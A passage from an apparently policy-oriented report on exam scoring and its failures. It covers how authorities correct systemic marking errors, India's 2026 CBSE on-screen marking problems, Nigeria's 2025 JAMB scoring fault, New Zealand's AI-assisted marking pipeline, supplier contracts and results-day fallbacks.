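Even so, requests tripled in 2026. The director of a school accountability centre told Menchaca that superintendents had learned from one another and from news coverage that they could and should ask for rescores.

### When one error affects thousands

A successful appeal corrects only the mark of the candidate who appealed. If 85% of a district's appeals in one grade succeed, the authority should suspect a common cause and review every candidate's script, including those from districts that did not appeal. In England, when an appeal reveals a failure in the assessment process, Ofqual's General Conditions require the awarding organisation to take all reasonable steps to identify other affected candidates, correct or mitigate the effect, and prevent a recurrence.

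Texas corrected one such problem well in September 2026. In an annual review, subject experts re-examined very short typed answers, such as single words, and decided that the original rules had been too strict. The state's example was a student who types "ferst" when the answer is "first". About 27,200 students gained credit, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), and none lost any. The state updated the ratings of affected schools without waiting for appeals, and no student had to pay $50 or know that there was a problem. The scoring engine had not marked any of these answers, but the same approach would work for a machine error.

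**Notification** should begin before the authority finishes re-marking, because a candidate who is about to accept a different course or pay for a resit needs to know that her result is in doubt. The authority should also tell schools, and any university that has received the results, what failed and give them a date for the corrected marks. If the fault made personal data inaccurate, for example because the engine scored only half an essay, the GDPR also requires the authority to pass the correction on to those who received the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

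**Re-scoring** has to cover every response that went through the faulty step, whether or not its mark looks wrong. After an error like the one in Massachusetts, the authority can find all of those responses only if it knows the cause. NZQA has an incident policy and an archive of reviews of past incidents, but in August 2026 ClearPoint found that NZQA's procedures for diagnosing faults were still incomplete. Because NZQA can't run earlier models, it would have to re-mark the affected scripts with a newer model or with human markers.

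The authority may also have to reconsider the cut score. Some authorities, such as New Zealand's, consider pass rates when they set it. If an engine had marked everyone too low, their staff might have lowered the cut score without realising why so many candidates were failing. Raising the marks without changing the cut score would then pass some candidates who hadn't reached the standard.

Marks that were too high are harder to deal with. Texas never lowers them on review. I think that is right for a school exam once results are out, because the candidate did nothing wrong and may already have made plans. The same rule would be dangerous in a licensing exam for nurses or pilots, where a mistaken pass could put other people at risk. Where candidates compete for a fixed number of places, keeping one person's inflated mark can deny another person a place. An authority should publish its rule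 before the exam, when it doesn't yet know who would gain.

**Repairing earlier decisions** takes more than a new certificate. In Texas, rescored results can arrive weeks after the school year ends, when a student may already expect to take a remedial class, and her school then has to change her timetable. An authority that wrongly failed someone should refund any resit fee and date the qualification from the original sitting. It can't give back a university place that has gone to somebody else, so it should agree with universities in advance how long they will hold offers for candidates whose results are under investigation.

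## Public digital infrastructure and suppliers

A scoring engine can mark only the text it receives, and its marks are useful only if they reach the right candidate. Delivering the text and matching marks to candidates depend on systems that an examination authority often doesn't run itself, such as a national identity service, a scanning company's software or a cloud host. Nigeria in 2025 and India in 2026 both had large exam failures in systems like these, though neither case involved AI marking.

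### What scoring needs from shared systems

Digital public infrastructure means shared systems that a state provides or governs, and that many organisations use to identify people, exchange data and issue credentials. Where it exists, a university can check certificates from many different exam boards through one service. A scoring pipeline needs four things from these systems and from the companies around them:

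- an identifier that connects each candidate with every page or file she produced
- capture that gets the whole script into the system and stops anyone from changing it afterwards
- hosting that copes with peak demand and limits who can see scripts and marks
- delivery of results that a university can verify and the authority can later correct

Public digital infrastructure and suppliers' systems have to work before an authority adds AI. A human marker can see that a page is blurred, but software that turns the page into text may produce a short, garbled answer. A scoring engine may then give that answer a low mark, as it would any weak answer.

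### India's on-screen marking in 2026

India's Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), a national school board, moved its Class 12 school-leaving exams to on-screen marking in 2026. About 1.7 million students took the exams, according to South First (2026). Students still write on paper, and the board has their answer books scanned. Human examiners, not AI, read the images on a screen and enter the marks. Kumari (2026), in *CBSE cuts re-evaluation fee to Rs 100; defends OSM*, reports that examiners must give marks for each step of an answer.

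After the results came out in May, students complained of blurred scans, missing pages, mismatched answer sheets and unmarked answers. IANS's *SC expresses concern over CBSE OSM evaluation system, seeks status report* (2026) describes petitions to the Supreme Court and the Delhi High Court that made these claims. The Supreme Court petition also blamed inadequate teacher training and cited a fall in the pass rate to 85.2%, though a lower pass rate doesn't prove that marking got worse. In July, the government told the court that it had resolved most of the individual cases in the petition and had set up a one-member commission to review the system.

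The Wire's *Coempt Eduteck's CBSE Contract Raises Questions* reports that examiners marked 13,583 CBSE answer sheets by hand because nobody could fix the quality of the scans. That is roughly one in a thousand, since The Wire's figures for the total range from just under 10 million to 15 million. But the count includes only scans that somebody recognised as bad. A sharp scan of an answer book with a page missing could have gone straight to an examiner. Counting pages would catch this. If every book has 32 pages, the system should reject a file with 31 images.

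Shukla (2026), in *CBSE OSM Evaluation Row*, describes a student whose case drew attention to a mix-up over his physics answer sheet. Re-evaluation gave him one more mark in each of two other subjects and left physics unchanged, and he disputes the board's explanation. Counting pages wouldn't catch a swapped script, but a barcode on every page, checked against the candidate's number at each step, would make such mix-ups rarer.

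The portal that examiners used also had security weaknesses. A 19-year-old researcher claimed that an intruder could get into examiners' accounts and change marks, according to The Week's *Marks or mayhem?* (2026). An auditor hired by CBSE had approved the portal before it went live, but a panel from the Indian Institutes of Technology then found critical weaknesses that the audit had missed. Free Press Journal's *IIT Panel Flags Inadequate Testing In CBSE OSM Portal* quotes a panel member as saying that the audit "was not sufficient". The panel found no evidence of leaked student data. An investigator would need reliable logs to determine whether anyone had changed a mark.

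Coempt Eduteck, a Hyderabad company, supplied the system. It won the contract only 66 days before the national rollout, according to NDTV's *Cbse Osm Evaluation Issues*. South First reports a student's allegation that all four bidders failed the technical evaluation in an earlier round of the tender, and that CBSE then rewrote its rules to favour Coempt. Careers360's *CBSE OSM controversy deepens as students allege fresh errors, seek grace marks* reports that Coempt blamed scanning errors rather than its portal. But Coempt's contract apparently covered scanning too, so the company would still be responsible for those errors.

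CBSE's best remedy was access to the original answer books. Students whose marks didn't change after verification could inspect theirs, according to Sruti (2026), in *CBSE Introduces Big Change*. An authority should keep the originals until the appeal period ends, because a scan can't settle a dispute about a page that was never scanned. Free Press Journal's *Union Education Minister Pralhad Joshi Reviews CBSE’s Academic & Exam Systems* reports that by late August the government had transferred CBSE's chairman and secretary over concerns about the system's purchase and rollout. CBSE has said it will consult students, teachers and parents before deciding whether to extend the system to Class 10.

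### A student number for life

India is also building shared systems for students' identities and certificates. The Automated Permanent Academic Account Registry (APAAR) gives each student a 12-digit number meant to last from school through university. DigiLocker, a government document wallet that opened in 2015, holds digitally signed documents, including CBSE mark sheets. Indian rules treat these documents as equal to paper originals. Both systems are in operation, and neither uses AI to mark exams.

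A lifelong number distinguishes two candidates with the same name and stays the same when a student moves school or changes her name. Employers can use it to verify a 20-year-old certificate, which makes forgery harder. If an authority discovers a scoring error years later, it can find the people affected. Researchers could also check whether students who narrowly failed under machine marking did as well later as those who narrowly failed under human marking.

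However, a permanent number alone wouldn't have prevented the physics mix-up, because it identifies the student but not her exam pages.

The main risk is that others use the records for purposes unrelated to exams. Once one number links all of a student's results, a lender could ask for school marks, an employer could ask how many times an applicant failed, and a government department could search the records for families it wants to investigate. APAAR is not known to have allowed any of these uses, but each would be easy to add once the links exist, and India's data-protection law gives state bodies considerable freedom to reuse data. A scoring supplier could also be tempted to feed earlier results into its engine, which should score only the candidate's answer.

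Consent is supposed to limit these risks. Schools create an APAAR number with a parent's consent, after matching the child's details with Aadhaar, the national identity number. In 2018 India's Supreme Court held that CBSE could not make Aadhaar compulsory for its exams. CBSE has since asked schools to include APAAR numbers when they register candidates, though schools can record that a parent refused. If schools press parents to agree, or a mismatched spelling delays a child's registration, the system is not voluntary in practice.

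An authority can get most of the benefit with less exposure by giving each candidate a new random number for every sitting and storing the file that links it to her permanent number separately. Markers and suppliers then see only the temporary number. The wallet should let her share a chosen certificate without revealing her failed attempts, and show her who has looked at it.

### Nigeria's 2025 entrance exam

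The Joint Admissions and Matriculation Board (JAMB) runs Nigeria's university entrance exam, the Unified Tertiary Matriculation Examination (UTME). Candidates take the multiple-choice test on computers, and software scores it out of 400 by comparing each answer with a key. In 2025 this simple scoring went wrong for 379,997 candidates, nearly a fifth of the total.

The trouble began with JAMB's practice of shuffling answer options to prevent cheating, so that neighbouring candidates see them in different orders. Suppose the right answer is B in the master version but D on one candidate's screen. If she picks D and the server doesn't account for the order she saw, it will compare her D with the key's B and mark her wrong. If this happened on every question, and each had four options in random order, candidates would get about a quarter of the marks however much they knew.

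JAMB's registrar gave the board's account on 14 May, five days after the results, in *Man Proposes, God Disposes* (Oloyede, 2025). He explains that JAMB runs the test on two systems, code-named KAD and LAG. After a practice exam, staff noticed that LAG wasn't shuffling the answer options and had this changed. Their tests, including a dummy run the day before the exam, found no problem.

On 25 April, the second day of the exam, staff discovered an omission in the LAG questions. They tested a correction over the next three days and applied it early on 29 April. The remaining sessions ran normally, but the answers from the earlier sessions still had to be corrected and uploaded again. Technicians from the company that served LAG failed to update some of the servers, and nobody noticed before JAMB released the results on 9 May. The fault affected 65 centres in Lagos, with 206,610 candidates,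 and 92 in the south-east, with 173,387.

TechCabal's *Inside the server glitch behind JAMB’s 380,000 scrambled UTME score* (2025) gives a slightly different explanation. According to outside experts who joined the review, the update that handled shuffled answers reached the KAD servers but not the Lagos ones before the exam began. The two accounts differ on which update was missing, but in both, some servers didn't get it. Evidently nobody confirmed that every server was running the same version.

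The fault was not visible in JAMB's national statistics. About 78.5% of candidates scored below 200, compared with 76% in 2024 and 77.5% in 2022, and the share scoring 300 or more was the highest in the 13 years of figures that Oloyede presented. Schools noticed the problem first, when principals who used a learning platform called Educare saw large gaps between its predicted scores and the results. The company's founder petitioned JAMB. The board brought forward a review it had planned for June, called in outside experts and critics, and found the source within about a day. Comparing each centre's results with its own results from earlier years would probably have exposed the problem before release, because the fault affected 157 centres concentrated in two areas.

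JAMB offered a free resit from 16 to 19 May, starting two days after JAMB announced it and in the middle of the school-leaving exams. According to Channels TV's *More students scored above 300 in 2025 UTME* (2025), JAMB scheduled only 336,845 candidates because it left out sessions at the affected centres that had run properly, though it also added some candidates it had previously been unable to verify. Of those scheduled, 21,082 were absent, and JAMB planned another sitting for people who had missed the exam.

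TVC News' *JAMB releases UTME re-sit results, uncovers high-tech fraud* reports that the share of candidates nationally who scored 200 or more, a common threshold for university entry, rose from 21.5% to 29.3%. That is about 145,000 more people, but the resit may not account for all of them because JAMB also released some results it had been withholding. Before the correction, a 19-year-old candidate in Lagos had reportedly taken her own life after receiving a low score.

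It is less clear that candidates needed to resit the exam. JAMB's spokesman ruled out re-marking but said the board could still retrieve the answers. If the board also had a record of the order in which each candidate saw the options, re-marking would have been quicker and spared candidates a second exam. If not, a resit was the only fair option. JAMB (2025) later gave another reason for the resit, that it would help confirm suspected cheating. Catching cheats is a legitimate aim, but it is a poor reason to make hundreds of thousands of people repeat an exam after the board's mistake.

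Oloyede apologised and accepted personal responsibility, including for the supplier's negligence. He was right to do so, because JAMB had chosen the supplier and released the results, and candidates had no contract with the company.

### Who answers for each link in New Zealand

New Zealand's pipeline is much smaller, but it also passes through several organisations. ClearPoint identifies most of them in its two reviews. The first, from 2025, lists Assessment Master as the test platform and RM Assessor as the system for human marking.

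| Link | Who runs it | A possible failure | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed responses | Test platform's provider | The last paragraph is missing | Provider for the data, NZQA for accepting them |
| Download and cleaning | NZQA staff | Someone misses a file or alters the text | NZQA |
| Cloud hosting | Amazon | The service stops during scoring | Amazon for the service, NZQA for late results |
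| Scoring model | NZQA | Marks are too low | NZQA |
| Flags | Anthropic's model, through Amazon | A worrying response goes unnoticed | NZQA, unless the service itself failed |
| Human marking | NZQA's markers, on RM's software | A mark goes to the wrong script | RM for a software fault, NZQA otherwise |

The last column is a judgement about who should fairly be responsible, not a description of NZQA's contracts. NZQA should answer to students for everything in the table. The division of responsibility matters afterwards, when NZQA has to get a fault repaired or recover its costs.

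Responsibility is hardest to assign where NZQA staff download and clean the provider's files by hand. If a paragraph disappears from a response, each side could blame the other. If the provider calculated a fingerprint of every response before download and NZQA did the same afterwards, comparing the two would show on which side the text had changed. NZQA should also keep the original beside the cleaned copy.

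NZQA built its scoring model from DeBERTa, which Microsoft published under the MIT licence, and from competition code under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences let anyone use the work free of charge and disclaim any warranty, so the original developers are unlikely to take responsibility for the scoring model. NZQA therefore has to do all the testing that a paying customer might expect of a supplier.

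The screening model flags signs of self-harm and violence as well as irrelevant writing. In an early test on 1,000 samples, it had 100% precision for off-topic responses: every response it flagged as off topic was off topic. That figure doesn't measure how many off-topic responses it missed, and it doesn't cover safety concerns. For a student in danger, a missed flag matters far more than a false one. NZQA would need to measure missed flags itself, whichever company supplies the model.

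Someone also needs to act on alerts. In August 2026 ClearPoint found that NZQA had a general service desk and an incident process, but had not defined who responds to alerts from the scoring platform or how staff hand over. It warned that issues could be left unaddressed, particularly between sittings.

### Buying or building

An authority that buys a scoring engine gets a supplier with experience of scoring other exams and a contract it can enforce. But the supplier may keep its methods secret, change its product or raise its price once the authority depends on it. An authority that builds its own engine controls the model, the training data and the timing of changes. It is also responsible for nearly every fault and, under the EU's AI Act, has a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

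NZQA has tried both buying and building a scoring engine, and its approach in 2025 reduced the risk of each. It bought an engine for live scoring and tested its own alongside it, so it could compare the two and would have kept some expertise if the vendor had withdrawn. But its own engine depends on a small data science team, which has to retrain and test every new version largely by hand. If two or three people left before a sitting, NZQA might have a working model but nobody who felt able to approve it.

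NZQA still depends on suppliers, even though it built its own system. Amazon's consultants designed the platform, which uses Amazon's tools for storage, scoring and deployment. ClearPoint considers this sound engineering, and using one provider keeps the system simple. However, NZQA would have to rebuild much of the platform to move to another host, even though it owns the scoring model.

Buying usually makes more sense for a small authority with one or two suitable exams, provided it keeps enough expertise to test what it buys. Building becomes more attractive when an authority has many scripts every year, a stable exam and permanent technical staff. In either case, the authority should own its marked scripts and test results, because it can't judge a replacement without them.

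### What the contract should contain

An authority has the most bargaining power before it signs. It should settle at least these terms:

| Term | What to require |
|---|---|
| Audit access | The authority and its chosen reviewers can inspect the logs and run their own scripts through the engine |
| Model changes | Written notice and fresh test results before any change, and none between final testing and the end of appeals |
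| Use of scripts | No training or product development without the authority's written permission |
| Data location | Named countries and subcontractors, including any backup locations |
| Incidents | A first report within 24 hours, even if nobody knows the cause yet, and a full explanation later |
| Exit | Scripts, marks and logs in a usable format, continued service until appeals end, then deletion |

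Large AI companies may retire models on their own timetables, so it is difficult to get them to agree to a ban on model changes. An authority that can't negotiate this should choose a version that the company has promised to support until appeals are over, or run a model on its own servers. The authority also needs its own lawful basis before it can allow a company to train on scripts.

CBSE's experience shows the value of exit terms. The Tribune's *Despite Class XII marking row, CBSE to retain Coempt Eduteck for re-evaluation* cites sources who said that Coempt would keep scanning answer sheets and supporting the process. Students were therefore relying on the company whose system they were complaining about. CBSE regained some control when it moved the answer-sheet data from Coempt's servers to its own, according to Careers360, and the technical panel helped develop a new examiners' portal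 from the old one's code. An authority whose contract gave it neither the data nor the code couldn't have done this during a dispute.

Payment terms affect quality too. According to The Wire's figures, the price was about 12 rupees a script under the contract value given for May 2025 and about 25 rupees in December. An official said Coempt would be paid for the scripts it actually scanned and uploaded. That protects CBSE from paying for work the company didn't do, but Coempt could still be paid for blurred scans. Under a better contract, CBSE would pay only for complete, readable scans, and someone other than the supplier would check a random sample.

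It should also fix the penalties in advance. CBSE decided in May to penalise Coempt, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *CBSE postpones Class XII re-evaluation timeline, penalises vendor over technical glitches*. Five months later, when asked whether it had imposed any penalty, CBSE's finance department replied, "No such information is available," according to Hindustan Times' *Payment, fine for CBSE vendor still up in the air* (2026). A fixed deduction for each missing page or day of delay would leave less to argue about. But no realistic penalty would cover the loss of thousands of university places, so penalties can't replace testing.

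### Candidates without a device or connection

An authority can hold exams on computers without requiring candidates to own a computer. Nigeria uses test centres for this reason, but the centres can have poor infrastructure. TechCabal reports that centres in the south-east relied on servers in Lagos, more than 450 kilometres away, and that candidates in earlier years had faced power cuts, crashes and failed logins.

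Test software should save answers on a machine in the room and, if the connection fails, upload them when it returns. Schools also need spare devices, and paper copies for a longer failure. If some candidates switch to paper, the authority has to check that their answers are marked to the same standard as typed ones. Candidates also need practice on the same software, or the exam will partly measure how quickly they can type.

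Paper exams can exclude people at a later stage. India's Class 12 students wrote their answers by hand but had to apply for re-evaluation through a website within a fixed period. In August a lawyer told the Supreme Court that the site had crashed and many students had been unable to apply. The court refused to reopen it, noting that the window had been open to everyone (*SC declines reopening of CBSE re-evaluation portal for class 12 answer sheets*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The government's lawyer said that 168,000 students had applied successfully.

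That figure shows that the site worked for many people, but not how many it didn't work for. An authority could find out from its server logs, which record unfinished applications. It would be simpler to let schools accept paper applications and to extend the deadline automatically by the length of any outage.

### When systems fail on results day

A fallback for results day has to deal with two failures: candidates can't get their correct results, or they can see results that may be wrong.

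Candidates need several ways to get their results that don't share the same weak point. Nigeria's JAMB lets candidates request a result without an internet connection, by text message from the phone they registered with. India's CBSE publishes results through DigiLocker as well as its own websites. The examination authority can also send schools a list securely beforehand, and it should send results directly to universities so that no one loses a place because a website is overloaded. If all these routes depend on one database, the authority should keep a signed copy elsewhere.

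The second failure calls for delaying release while staff check the results. They should confirm that the number of candidates who sat the exam matches both the number of complete scripts and the number of results, and that every server used the approved software version. They should also check each centre and each question separately. The authority can then hold back any results it doubts and release the rest. Nigeria could have published results for 725 of its 882 centres on time while it corrected the results from the other 157, provided universities waited for all the results before filling places.

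Machine scoring makes short delays easier to manage. New Zealand's platform scores scripts in batches after the exam, so an outage of a few hours need not affect anyone, and staff can rerun a failed batch. But if the engine had proved unreliable in May 2026, markers would have faced more than twice as much work again. Before the exam, an authority needs to have extra markers under contract and universities' agreement to accept a later results date if needed.
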